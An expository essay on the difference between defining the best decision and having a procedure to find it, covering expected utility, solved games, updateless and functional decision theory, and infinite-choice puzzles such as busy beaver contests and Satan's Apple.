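# Defining the best decision without saying how to compute it

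## What is the difference between defining the best decision and saying how to find it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a machine, ought to choose among its options. A decision theorist can define optimality by stating the property that makes a decision the best available, or can give a decision procedure, which is a set of steps an agent can carry out to arrive at a decision. For example, the best route through forty towns can be defined as the shortest round trip that visits them all, but a driver who knows this definition still needs a way to find that route.

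Some decision theories define the best decision without saying how to find it. One is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which says the best decision is the one prescribed by the policy with the highest expected utility, as judged before any observation. Vladimir Nesov defended it in 2010 as a definition of this kind. "Policy" and "expected utility" both have exact meanings, which a small example can introduce.

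### Expected utility, policies and the best option

Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, works through the choice of whether to take an umbrella. The options are to take it or leave it. An outcome is an option together with the weather that follows, and the utility of an outcome is a number for how good it is for the agent. Hansson puts 15 on having the umbrella in any weather, 0 on rain without it, and 18 on a dry day without it. If an option can lead to n outcomes, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and utilities u₁ to uₙ, its expected utility is

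p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

With a 10% chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 15 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, so the agent should leave it at home. With a 50% chance of rain, the expected utility of leaving it falls to 9, so the agent should take it.

The maximum is easy to confuse with the option that attains it. Here the maximum, or max, is 16.2, the highest expected utility available. The option that attains it, leaving the umbrella at home, is what mathematicians call the argmax. An agent can carry out the argmax because it is an option, not a number. The maximum is a single number, but several options may attain it. If the chance of rain is exactly one in six, both options have an expected utility of 15, so neither is better.

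A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every input the agent might receive. Suppose the chance of rain is 50%, and the agent first hears a forecast that is right 90% of the time, whether or not it rains. Two possible forecasts and two actions make four policies. Taking the umbrella only when the forecast is rain has an expected utility of 15.6. Always taking it has 15, never taking it has 9, and taking it only when the forecast is dry has 8.4. Four policies are easy to compare, but with ten possible inputs and ten actions for each, there are ten billion.

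Not everyone accepts that a rational agent must maximize expected utility. Hansson describes a gas leak that a factory can stop by sending in a repairman, who then has a 90% chance of dying, or by venting the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom then has a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and venting the gas leads to 10, yet Hansson thinks a rational person could decline to send him. This dispute is about what makes a decision best, which is a separate question from how to find the best decision once a standard has been chosen.

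"Descriptive" has two senses here. Decision theorists such as Hansson normally call a theory descriptive if it is about how people actually choose, and normative if it is about how they should choose. Someone who calls a definition of optimality descriptive means that it describes what the best decision is without saying how to reach it. In Hansson's vocabulary, such a definition is normative.

### Chess

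In chess, there is an enormous gap between defining the best move and finding it. Once the players have drawn colours, the game involves no chance, and both players can see everything. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) concludes from these two facts, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games already had, that every position belongs to one of three classes. Either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. We can assign these classes the values +1, −1 and 0 respectively, always from White's point of view.

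To find out which value a position has, one starts from the end of the game and works back:

- If the game is over, the value is the result.
- If it is White's turn, the value is the highest among the positions that White can move to.
- If it is Black's turn, the value is the lowest among the positions that Black can move to.

Game theorists call this backward induction. It assigns a value to every position because every game of chess ends. A game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which by Shannon's count limits any game to 6,350 moves.

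In an invented position near the end of a game, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and every reply ends the game.

| White's move | Results of Black's three replies | Value, if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, 0, +1 | 0 |
| B | +1, +1, −1 | −1 |
| C | 0, +1, 0 | 0 |

The value of the position is 0, the largest number in the last column, and the argmax contains two moves, A and C. Moves A and B each win against two of Black's three replies, but B is the only move White must avoid, because Black will answer it with the third reply.

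The same three rules determine what should happen from the opening position. Shannon pictured two players of unlimited intellect who sit down at the board and survey the pieces. Then either one resigns, or one offers a draw and the other accepts.

Nobody else can do the calculation. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give about 10³ possibilities. A game of 40 moves on each side then has 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one variation every microsecond would need "over 10⁹⁰ years" to choose its first move, though his figures actually give more than 10¹⁰⁶ years. A dictionary listing the right move for each position is also impractical, because it would need roughly 10⁴³ entries.

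Shannon therefore proposed that a real program should look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions it reaches, mainly by counting material, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, and so on. One of the paper's diagrams applies this to a tree of the same shape as the one above. If Black makes the best replies, White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. The calculation is the same as in backward induction, but the numbers at the ends of the branches are guesses about unfinished games. This decision procedure may therefore pick a bad move, whereas full backward induction defines the best move but cannot be run.

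A mathematician can sometimes learn something about the value of a game without learning how to play it. Shannon gives the example of a version of chess in which a player may pass. White must then have at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of a position that offered no winning move. This proof gives a lower bound on the max but doesn't identify the argmax. White still can't tell from it whether to pass or move, because it doesn't establish whether a winning move exists.

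### Checkers, where the calculation did happen

Checkers has the same structure as chess but is smaller, with about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as grandmasters had suspected for decades. The rules already determined this result, in the sense that backward induction picks out exactly one, but finding it took work that began in 1989, stopped in 1996 because the problem was still too hard, and resumed in 2001.

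The team worked from both ends of the game. Working backward, they computed the value of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, about 39 trillion positions in all. A second search started from the opening and followed lines of play until they reached positions in this database. The team roughly estimated that this forward search examined 10¹⁴ positions, a tiny fraction of the total. That was enough because most of the tree doesn't affect the answer. Suppose Black already has one opening move that secures a draw. To show that another opening move is no better, the search only has to find one White reply that holds Black to a draw. It doesn't need to check whether White has an even better reply. So a method can compute the answer correctly while skipping nearly all the lines of play that the definition covers.

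The team has a weak solution, which is game researchers' term for a result and a strategy that secures it from the opening position. A strong solution would give the value of every position that can arise. With only a weak solution, the checkers program never loses, but if its opponent blunders, the stored proof may not contain the winning reply. For the board game Hex on large boards, mathematicians know only that the first player can win, not how.

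*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reported that Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw with perfect play. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, and expected it to remain unsolved for a long time unless someone invented new technology.

### Three grades of definition

Statements about the best decision differ in how much they offer to someone who has to act, and it helps to separate three grades.

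Some phrases name the ideal without defining it. If a player is told to "play the objectively strongest move" but strength has not been defined, the player has no way to identify that move, and a faster computer would not help. Notation can hide this problem. Telling the player to choose the move m that maximizes G(m), where G(m) is the goodness of m, makes the advice look mathematical but adds no information until someone defines G.

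Backward induction in chess is a real definition, one that a computer without limits could carry out. Every term in it comes down to the rules of the game and to comparisons between numbers, so a programmer could write it out in full today. Given enough time and memory, the program would print the best move. (Exactness alone does not guarantee this much. Mathematicians can state some quantities exactly that no program computes, however long it runs.)

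Some procedures can run on a real machine. Shannon mentions a device that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 to play the chess ending of king and rook against king, which forced checkmate however its human opponent played. Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from piles, has a procedure for the whole game, which is to write the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches become 01, 10 and 11, so each column holds two ones and the player to move is in a losing position. Backward induction would reach the same result by examining every continuation, but the binary rule needs only the current pile sizes. Westinghouse exhibited a machine that played perfect Nim.

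Better hardware can turn a definition that only an unlimited computer could use into a procedure that a real one can run. The checkers team spent seven years computing its database of positions with eight pieces or fewer, finishing in 1996, and found in 2001 that the same computation took a month. Better hardware cannot define an ideal that has only been named, such as "the strongest move", because somebody still has to say what strength is.

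### The same distinction in ethics, economics and AI

Moral philosophers drew this distinction while debating act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good. Critics objected that anyone who stopped to compare the consequences of helping a drowning man with those of leaving him would, in effect, have decided not to help. Bales (1971) answered in *Act-utilitarianism* that such critics confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. Philosophers now call the first a criterion of rightness and the second a decision procedure.

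Herbert Simon supplied the terms economists use for this distinction. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. His example is a travelling salesman who wants the shortest route. A best route exists, and checking every route would find it, but forty towns allow about 10⁴⁶ round trips. Simon concluded that for such problems a theory of rationality has to be about efficient ways of finding good answers.

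Russell and Subramanian brought the point into AI in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They define a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximize its expected utility, given the information it has. They hold that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. A program that searched Shannon's entire tree would be calculatively rational, but Russell and Subramanian remark that it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to pick the right move.

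Russell and Subramanian describe an agent by its policy, a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action, and they distinguish the policy from the program that implements it on a particular machine. While the program is still calculating, the policy returns a null action, meaning that the agent does nothing. Two chess programs that would settle on the same move can therefore have quite different policies if one moves in good time and the other is still calculating when its clock runs out. The slow program's policy is terrible, even though its answer is correct. Their remedy is bounded optimality, which defines the best program that a given machine can run instead of the best action.

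## What does updateless decision theory define, and what does it leave open?

Like Russell and Subramanian, Wei Dai evaluates an agent by its policy, but in updateless decision theory (UDT) he evaluates the policy using only what the agent knew before it observed anything. This can change which decision is best, as in Nesov's counterfactual mugging thought experiment. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that reasons from what it now knows will refuse, because it can no longer gain anything by paying.

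In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) gives the agent $100 to start with and averages over both sides of the coin. An agent that refuses to pay keeps $100 on either side. If Omega always predicts correctly, an agent whose policy is to pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, which averages $5,050, so under UDT it should pay. Even if Omega is sometimes wrong, paying is the better policy as long as it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point, because 1% of $10,000 equals the $100 payment.

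### How UDT1 chooses an output

Dai treats the agent as an algorithm, S, and the world as a program that runs S as a subroutine wherever the agent acts. S receives an input X, which records everything the agent remembers and perceives, and returns an output Y, which is the agent's decision. If S returns Y on input X, every part of the world program that calls S with X receives Y. The choice also affects programs that never call S but contain an equivalent subroutine, because equivalent subroutines return the same output. An agent's decision on heads can therefore affect what Omega predicts on tails.

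*Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short note by Tyrrell McAllister, restates the theory in symbols. To specify an agent of the original kind, which Dai now calls UDT1, its builder has to supply:

- the inputs the agent might receive and the outputs it might return
- a list of programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, whose behaviour the agent cares about
- the execution histories that each program might have, where an execution history is a full record of how the program runs
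- a utility function U, which gives a number to every sequence E that contains one execution history for each program
- a "mathematical intuition" M, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as in E if the agent returned Y on input X

For each possible output, the agent then works out

EU(Y) = the sum, over every sequence E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and returns the output with the highest total. This is the same kind of sum as in the umbrella example, with sequences of execution histories as the outcomes and M as the source of the probabilities.

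The input X identifies which of its possible decisions the agent is making, but the agent doesn't use X to rule out programs or histories. The theory is updateless because, after seeing heads, the agent still counts what happens on tails. Its answers often match those of ordinary learning from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent states the probability of red and is scored on accuracy. The best policy is to report the share of red among the remaining balls, so after one red ball the agent should say 4/9, as would a statistician who updated on each draw.

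### Why UDT1.1 chooses the policy first

UDT1 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone tosses a coin and shows the result to the agent, who then picks $10 or $20. The agent receives what it picked if it would have picked the same amount had the coin landed the other way, and otherwise gets nothing. There are four possible policies, because the agent can pick either amount after heads and either amount after tails.

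| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |

The best policy is to pick $20 on both heads and tails. But a UDT1 agent that has seen heads compares only its two outputs, and it needs M to estimate what it would have done on tails. Suppose M gives a probability q that its counterpart on tails picks $10, whatever the agent picks now. Then picking $10 has an expected utility of 10q and picking $20 has 20(1 − q), so the agent picks $10 if q is above 2/3. If q is 0.8, the expected utilities are 8 and 4. If M gives the same probability on tails, the agent picks $10 there too. Its expectation about itself was correct, but it gets $10 when it could have had $20. If M had treated the two choices as certain to match, the agent would have picked $20.

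Dai repaired the theory in February 2010. The new version, UDT1.1, sets the input aside and chooses a whole policy f, which McAllister calls an input-output mapping. M now takes the policy instead of a single input and output, and the agent computes

EU(f) = the sum, over every sequence E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

for every policy. It finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility, and only then looks at its input X and returns f*(X). In the coin example the four sums are 10, 0, 0 and 20, so a UDT1.1 agent picks $20 whichever side it sees. It no longer has to guess what it would have done on the other side, since each policy already contains the answer.

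Dai made the repair because of a game in which Omega copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and lets each choose A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. If M treats the copies as certain to match, both options look worthless. If M treats them as certain to differ, both options look equally good, so both copies may break the tie by choosing A and get nothing. A UDT1.1 agent finds two winning policies, one with copy 1 choosing A and copy 2 choosing B, and one with the choices reversed. These policies also tie, but if both copies break the tie in the same way, they will adopt the same policy and choose differently.

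This works because the copies share their source code and their preferences. Dai left open what should happen between agents that differ. In a variant he later described, two agents get nothing if they choose alike, and otherwise one gets 4 and the other gets 5. He saw no principled way for them to decide who gets the 5.

### The cost of comparing every policy

An agent with two outputs and ten-bit inputs has 1,024 possible inputs, so it has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. Shannon estimated that a game of chess has 10¹²⁰ variations. Each extra bit of input squares the number of policies. Ten bits is little more than a computer normally uses to store one letter of text, whereas an input in UDT contains the agent's entire memory. A UDT1 agent would have only two outputs to compare for any input, but it would depend on M to predict its choices on the other 1,023 inputs.

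Dai said he had described the algorithm as a brute-force search only for simplicity, and that a real agent would probably do something cleverer. For the urn, he suggested that an agent could approximate the best predictions by generating a large number of random policies and working out the average score of each. But there are 671 possible histories of draws after which the agent has to make a prediction. If each prediction is a random number between 0 and 1, the chance that all of them fall within 0.1 of the right value is less than one in 10⁴⁶⁹. A policy can score fairly well on average even if some of its predictions are further off, but random sampling would still take far too long to find a good one.

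These numbers are finite. But an agent that can't assume any limit on its future memory also can't assume any limit on the length of its inputs, so it has infinitely many policies to compare. McAllister raised this difficulty with Nesov in an online discussion in 2010.

### The exchange between McAllister and Nesov

McAllister first asked whether the list of world programs had to be finite. Nesov thought it made no difference in principle, because one can replace an infinite list of programs with a single program that takes an extra parameter. McAllister was not sure the same trick would work for policies, since a UDT1.1 agent has to compute a separate sum for each one. Nesov answered that any infinite object in a problem has a finite description, and that the agent's task is to turn that description into a finite description of the solution.

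McAllister accepted this, but thought it helped with only part of the theory. An execution history may be infinitely long, but the agent only feeds histories into U and M. Dai had treated both as black boxes, so he didn't need to explain how they handle infinite objects. He did need to explain how the agent compares policies, because that is the part of the algorithm he spelled out. If there are infinitely many policies, a finite description of the set doesn't tell the agent how to find the best one, and there may not be a best one. McAllister added that both versions of UDT require a sum over all sequences of execution histories, which may not be well defined if there are infinitely many sequences.

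Nesov replied that it was fine if no maximum existed. An agent might, for example, be in a contest to define the largest natural number it can, and its computational resources would then limit how well it did. He called the "algorithm" descriptive, meaning that it defines the optimal decision but doesn't say how to compute it. McAllister said he hadn't realised the theory was meant to be incomplete in this way.

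Besides this reading of UDT, Nesov's reply contains three claims:

- It does no harm if no policy is best.
- It is sometimes possible to remove the infinities from a problem.
- It is almost always possible to find a finite approximation that gets better with more resources and ingenuity.

Nesov's reading answers the complaint that a UDT1.1 agent could never finish its search, since a definition doesn't have to finish. But it makes a missing maximum look worse, because a definition is supposed to pick something out. In McAllister's formula, f* is the policy whose expected utility equals the maximum. If there is no maximum, no policy meets that condition, and UDT doesn't define a best decision. When Nesov says that resources will limit how well the agent does, he is in effect proposing a different standard from the one in the formula. Under his standard, which may be a good one, the agent should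 do as well as its resources allow.

Some problems with infinitely many options are easy to solve. If an agent must choose the whole number n that maximizes 100 − (n − 7)², a line of algebra shows that 7 is best. One such case is enough to prove that an agent can sometimes find the best of infinitely many options, but it doesn't help an agent tell whether its own problem is of this kind.

The claim about finite approximations is much stronger and also vaguer. Nesov didn't say which problems he had in mind, so it is unclear what "almost always" covers. Improving an approximation could also mean either bringing its value as close as one likes to the best possible value or merely beating the previous answer. In the contest to name a large number, a contestant can improve forever without getting nearer to a best answer, because there isn't one. The mention of ingenuity makes the claim even harder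 to test, since anyone who fails to find an approximation may not have been ingenious enough.

Nesov did not deal separately with the infinite sum, which is arguably a bigger problem than a missing maximum. When no number is the largest, an agent can still tell which of two numbers is larger, but if two policies have undefined expected utilities, it may have no way to compare them. UDT could plausibly face this problem, because Dai suggested that the default setting for a general decision theory should be the physicist Max Tegmark's Level 4 multiverse, in which every mathematical structure also exists physically. An agent there has infinitely many structures to care about from the start.

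McAllister's last request was for more detail about when one can remove infinities and when a finite approximation exists. Work on turning UDT into something an agent could run has continued since. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of pseudonymous posts, presents an algorithm as the "current best attempt" to adapt the theory to an agent with more limited computing power.

### What "mathematical intuition" leaves unsaid

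If every problem were small, the infinities would not matter, but M would still be missing. An agent that knows the world program in full could in principle deduce the consequences of each choice, but it usually can't do so in practice. Dai called handling this uncertainty about logic and mathematics an open problem, so he assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies the probabilities. He wrote that even the rule of maximizing expected utility under this kind of uncertainty was a temporary placeholder.

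McAllister's note places almost no conditions on M. For each input and output, its probabilities must not be negative and must add up to 1. According to a footnote, Dai usually assumes M can read the source code of the world programs, but the theory doesn't specify how much of it M can read. M is like the "goodness" of a chess move before anyone has defined goodness. The formula for EU(f) is exact, but it doesn't define a best policy until someone supplies M, after which it does so for any finite problem.

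Updateless decision theory also leaves the utility function unspecified, and Dai counted translating human preferences faithfully into preferences about programs as a second open problem. Every theory of expected utility takes the agent's preferences as given, but leaving the probabilities unspecified is more unusual. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can get the chance of rain from weather records, but there are no records of what happens when a fixed program returns something other than what it does return.

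In 2010 McAllister and Nesov also argued about how much freedom this gap allows. McAllister claimed that a UDT1 agent could win the game with two numbered copies without Dai's repair, given a suitable M. On input 1, his M assigns probability 1 to the copies choosing differently if the agent chooses A, and to both choosing B if it chooses B. On input 2, it assigns probability 1 to both choosing A if the agent chooses A, and to the copies choosing differently if it chooses B. Copy 1 therefore chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both collect their $10.

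Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had decided which choices were correct and then picked an M that would produce them. Nesov pointed out that the same method could "prove" that some agent makes the worst possible choice in any situation. McAllister replied that he had only meant to show that a winning UDT1 agent exists. Dai hadn't said where M comes from, so an agent with this M still counted as a UDT1 agent.

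McAllister then tried to derive M from conditions that don't mention the right answer. M had to predict the outcome of each choice with certainty, and the agent had to get the utility it expected. M also had to predict correctly what would happen if someone intervened to change one copy's choice but not the other's. He worked through the cases and found that only two versions of M met all these conditions in the copying game, and that both win. He wasn't optimistic that the conditions would be enough in general.

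The coin example shows that they aren't. Take an M that assigns probability 1 to the agent picking $10 on both sides. The agent expects $10 for picking $10, and it gets $10. If someone changed only its choice on heads to $20, it would get nothing, and M predicts this correctly too. This M therefore meets all of McAllister's conditions, yet a UDT1 agent that has it gets only $10. The conditions ensure only that the agent can't do better by changing one choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In the copying game both equilibria of this kind happen to be optimal, but in the coin game one pays $10 and the other pays $20.

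Nesov objected to the conditions for a different reason. Two versions of M remained, and the agent couldn't tell from the problem which was right, so he thought it unreasonable for M to be certain. He wanted M to be a general algorithm that examines any world program and estimates what would follow from a given output. It should be uncertain when it can't work out the answer, and revise its estimates as it gets more computing time. He regarded the question of what M should be as a scientific problem, and accepted that, on the current understanding, one could build UDT agents that choose badly. His requirements for M are sensible, but they limit his defence of UDT. Until the right M is known, we don't know which decision UDT defines as optimal, except in problems simple enough that any reasonable M would give the same result.

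UDT1.1 relies less on M, because the agent no longer needs M to predict its own choices on other inputs. In the coin example, the policy alone determines the payoff. But in counterfactual mugging, the agent still has to examine Omega's prediction program and judge how accurate it is. If the program is too complicated to trace, the agent has to rely on M for that judgement.

### The same gap in functional decision theory

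Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a similar gap. An agent that follows it asks what would happen if the theory itself recommended one act or another. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper on the theory for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to compute the probabilities the theory needs, though he notes that they identify this as its main open question.

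One of his examples has two transparent boxes. The left box holds $1,000. The right box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the right box. To see that this is better than taking both, the agent must suppose that the theory recommended both. But the theory is a mathematical function, so supposing that it gives a different output means supposing a mathematical falsehood.

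Mathematicians reason from false suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but there a false supposition implies everything. Schwarz points out that, on this model, if the theory had recommended both boxes, the right box would be empty, and it would also contain $1 million and a round square. The agent can't simply revise its probabilities either. It would presumably stay certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, some of which entail the function's actual output, and no ordinary probability function lets it also be certain that the output is different.

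He also asks whether the theory's answers to other problems would stay the same if it had answered one problem differently. The best choice in the coin example depends on the answer. If the agent supposes that it picks $20 on heads and holds its choice on tails fixed at $10, then $20 looks worthless, but if its choice on tails changes too, $20 is the better pick.

Schwarz also rejects the theory's verdicts. He thinks that someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should obviously pay, even if people who refuse to pay are less likely to be blackmailed. This is a disagreement about what makes a decision best. His complaint about impossible suppositions would stand even if he accepted the verdicts, because it is about whether the theory is defined fully enough to produce verdicts at all.

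UDT faces the same complaint, and Nesov noticed the difficulty in 2010. He wrote that if copy 1 will in fact choose A, then the supposition that it chooses B is inconsistent and implies anything. He answered that the agent probably can't prove the inconsistency, so it can still assign probabilities to what would follow from each choice. This is more promising than reasoning from a supposition the agent knows to be false, but it requires a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent has not yet proved or refuted.

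## What if no option is best, or an option has no defined value?

Some problems would have no best policy even if someone supplied the missing mathematical intuition. The lack of a best policy is harmful in some of these problems and harmless in others, though Nesov thought it did no harm. The difference is easiest to see in problems that involve no chance.

### When the best value is out of reach

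Suppose an agent can choose any positive whole number n, and choosing n has a utility of 1 − 1/n. Choosing 1 has a utility of 0, choosing 2 has a utility of 0.5, and choosing 100 has a utility of 0.99. No choice is best, because n + 1 always has a higher utility than n. The supremum of the utilities, which is the smallest number that none of them exceeds, is 1, but no choice attains it.

An option is epsilon-optimal if its value is within a chosen margin, epsilon, of the best attainable value or, if there isn't one, of the supremum. In this problem any n of at least 1/epsilon is epsilon-optimal, so an agent willing to lose 0.01 can choose 100. The missing maximum is harmless here because the agent knows in advance that no other number would have been better by more than 0.01.

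If the utility of choosing n is n, the supremum is infinite and no option comes near it. An agent that chooses a million could have done better by another million, or by any other amount.

These two agents rank the numbers in the same order but would accept different gambles. The first prefers a certain 2 to an even chance of 1 or any larger number, however large, because the gamble is always worth less than 0.5 to it. The second would give up a certain 2 for an even chance of 1 or 4, which is worth 2.5 to it. Whether an option counts as nearly best therefore depends on what the agent would risk to improve on it.

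In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) consider a case in which God lets someone live for any finite time they choose. If the utility of a longer life has an upper limit, Arntzenius and colleagues would advise asking for a very large number of years. If utility grows in proportion to the length of life, they think they can't give even this vague advice unless someone stipulates an arbitrary threshold. They can only rank the choices, for example by saying that asking for two years is better than asking for one.

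### Naming the largest number

Nesov's largest-number contest has an infinite supremum. The contest needs a rule for what counts as defining a number, because the effect of a contestant's resources depends on it.

In Tibor Radó's 1962 busy beaver game, contestants enter a very small computer program that must eventually stop. Radó scored the programs by how many 1s they had written, but he also counted their steps, and the step count is simpler to work with.

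The programs are Turing machines. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, all containing 0 at the start, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of n states. For each state and each symbol the head might read, a rule determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The following machine has two states.

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
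|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | stop |

The machine starts in state A. It writes a 1 and moves right, writes another and moves left, passes over the first 1, and writes two more. On the sixth step it reads a 1 in state B and stops. No two-state machine that eventually stops runs longer, so S(2), the busy beaver value for two states, is 6.

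S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, explain why no program can compute it for every n. With such a program, anyone could find out whether an n-state machine ever stops by computing S(n) and running the machine for that many steps. If it was still going, it would run forever. But Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question for every machine. An upper limit on S(n) would work just as well, so no program can compute one for every n either.

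Mathematicians can still find S(n) for some small values of n, such as S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and Blanchard and colleagues later proved that this is S(5). Their online collaboration reduced nearly 17 trillion five-state machines to 181,385,789 that needed checking, and wrote programs that classified almost all of these. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, including one that settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The collaboration completed a computer-checked proof in 2024, so a contestant could have entered the winning machine 35 years before anyone could show that it had won.

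With six states, the numbers are too large for ordinary notation. Blanchard and colleagues report that S(6) is greater than 2↑↑↑5. Two arrows stand for a tower of powers, so 2↑↑4 is 2^(2^(2^2)), or 65,536. The number 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of 2s whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 2s. A pseudonymous contributor set a new six-state record in June 2025 and broke it nine days later (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

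Nobody knows whether the current record is the maximum. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the collaboration's list of undecided cases still had 1,303 six-state machines on 30 October 2026. Deciding whether Antihydra and several other machines stop involves questions similar to the unsolved Collatz problem. That problem is whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge used an AI system to prove rules that describe many steps at once for 11 six-state machines. The researchers still don't know whether any of the 11 stops.

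A limit on the size of entries guarantees that one of them is best, since there are only about 6 × 10¹⁶ six-state machines, but it doesn't identify which one. For larger machines, extra computing power may not help. One 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew S(25) could in principle settle the conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, mathematicians cannot use them to prove the value of S(748).

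Resources matter even less if the contest accepts any exact definition. "S(10¹⁰⁰)" takes only a few symbols to write, and it defines a larger number than any program small enough to fit in the observable universe could print. Another contestant can beat it by adding 1. The result depends mostly on how much each contestant can write and which definitions the judges accept.

A deadline works like a limit on size, because a contestant can write only finitely many different entries in ten minutes. So Nesov's remark about resources is correct for an agent with fixed resources, but an agent that chooses when to stop has a harder problem.

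### When every improvement leads towards a bad result

The philosopher John Pollock illustrated this problem in 1983 with a bottle of EverBetter wine, which improves forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) summarizes his puzzle about when to drink the wine. If the drinker is immortal and doesn't mind waiting, waiting another day is always better than drinking now, but a drinker who always waits never tastes the wine.

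This can happen even if the quality of the wine has an upper limit. If the wine is worth 1 − 1/n on day n, each plan to open it a day later is better than the one before, but the limit of these plans is never to open it. A drinker who waits whenever waiting is an improvement therefore gets 0, while one who opens the wine on day 100 gets 0.99.

A small risk is enough to restore a best day. If the wine is worth n on day n, but there is a 1% chance each day that the bottle breaks, its expected value on day n is n × 0.99ⁿ, which is highest on days 99 and 100. Ordinary drinkers face risks of this kind, so they don't have Pollock's problem, but a definition of optimality that is supposed to cover every decision also has to cover cases without such risks.

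In Satan's Apple, a puzzle by Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take whichever she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible, so taking every piece is worse for her than taking none.

Satan asks Eve to consider just the first piece. If she takes only finitely many others, taking the first gives her more apple and she can still stay in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway, so she might as well have it. Either way, she does better to take it. The same argument applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

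Suppose staying in the Garden is worth 10 and the whole apple is worth 1. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Taking the first n pieces is then worth 11 − 1/2ⁿ. The supremum is 11, and seven pieces bring Eve within 0.01 of it. Taking every piece is worth only 1, which is less than the 10 she gets by taking none.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek discuss this pattern in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*. They call the option that the sequence approaches a "limit choice", and its utility is much lower than the limit of the utilities in the sequence. So even when the agent can keep improving its approximation, a missing maximum is harmless only if the agent eventually stops improving it.

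If Eve must choose all her pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues think that Satan's argument fails. A similar argument works when there are finitely many options. Suppose someone has finitely many outfits, and their green trousers would improve any outfit without them. One of the outfits must be best, and it must include the green trousers, because otherwise swapping them in would improve it. Eve has no best combination of pieces, so this reasoning doesn't apply to her. She should take some large finite number of pieces and leave the rest.

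A UDT1.1 agent compares whole policies, so it would rank taking everything below taking nothing, but its formula would not determine how many pieces to take. A UDT1 agent is at greater risk of taking everything because it considers one input at a time. If its mathematical intuition holds its other choices fixed, it will take every piece for the reason Satan gives.

### How an agent could stop

If Eve has to decide about the pieces one after another, a good plan may not be enough. She might intend to take a million pieces and no more. But once she has them, taking the next one is still better for her, and the same is true of each piece after that.

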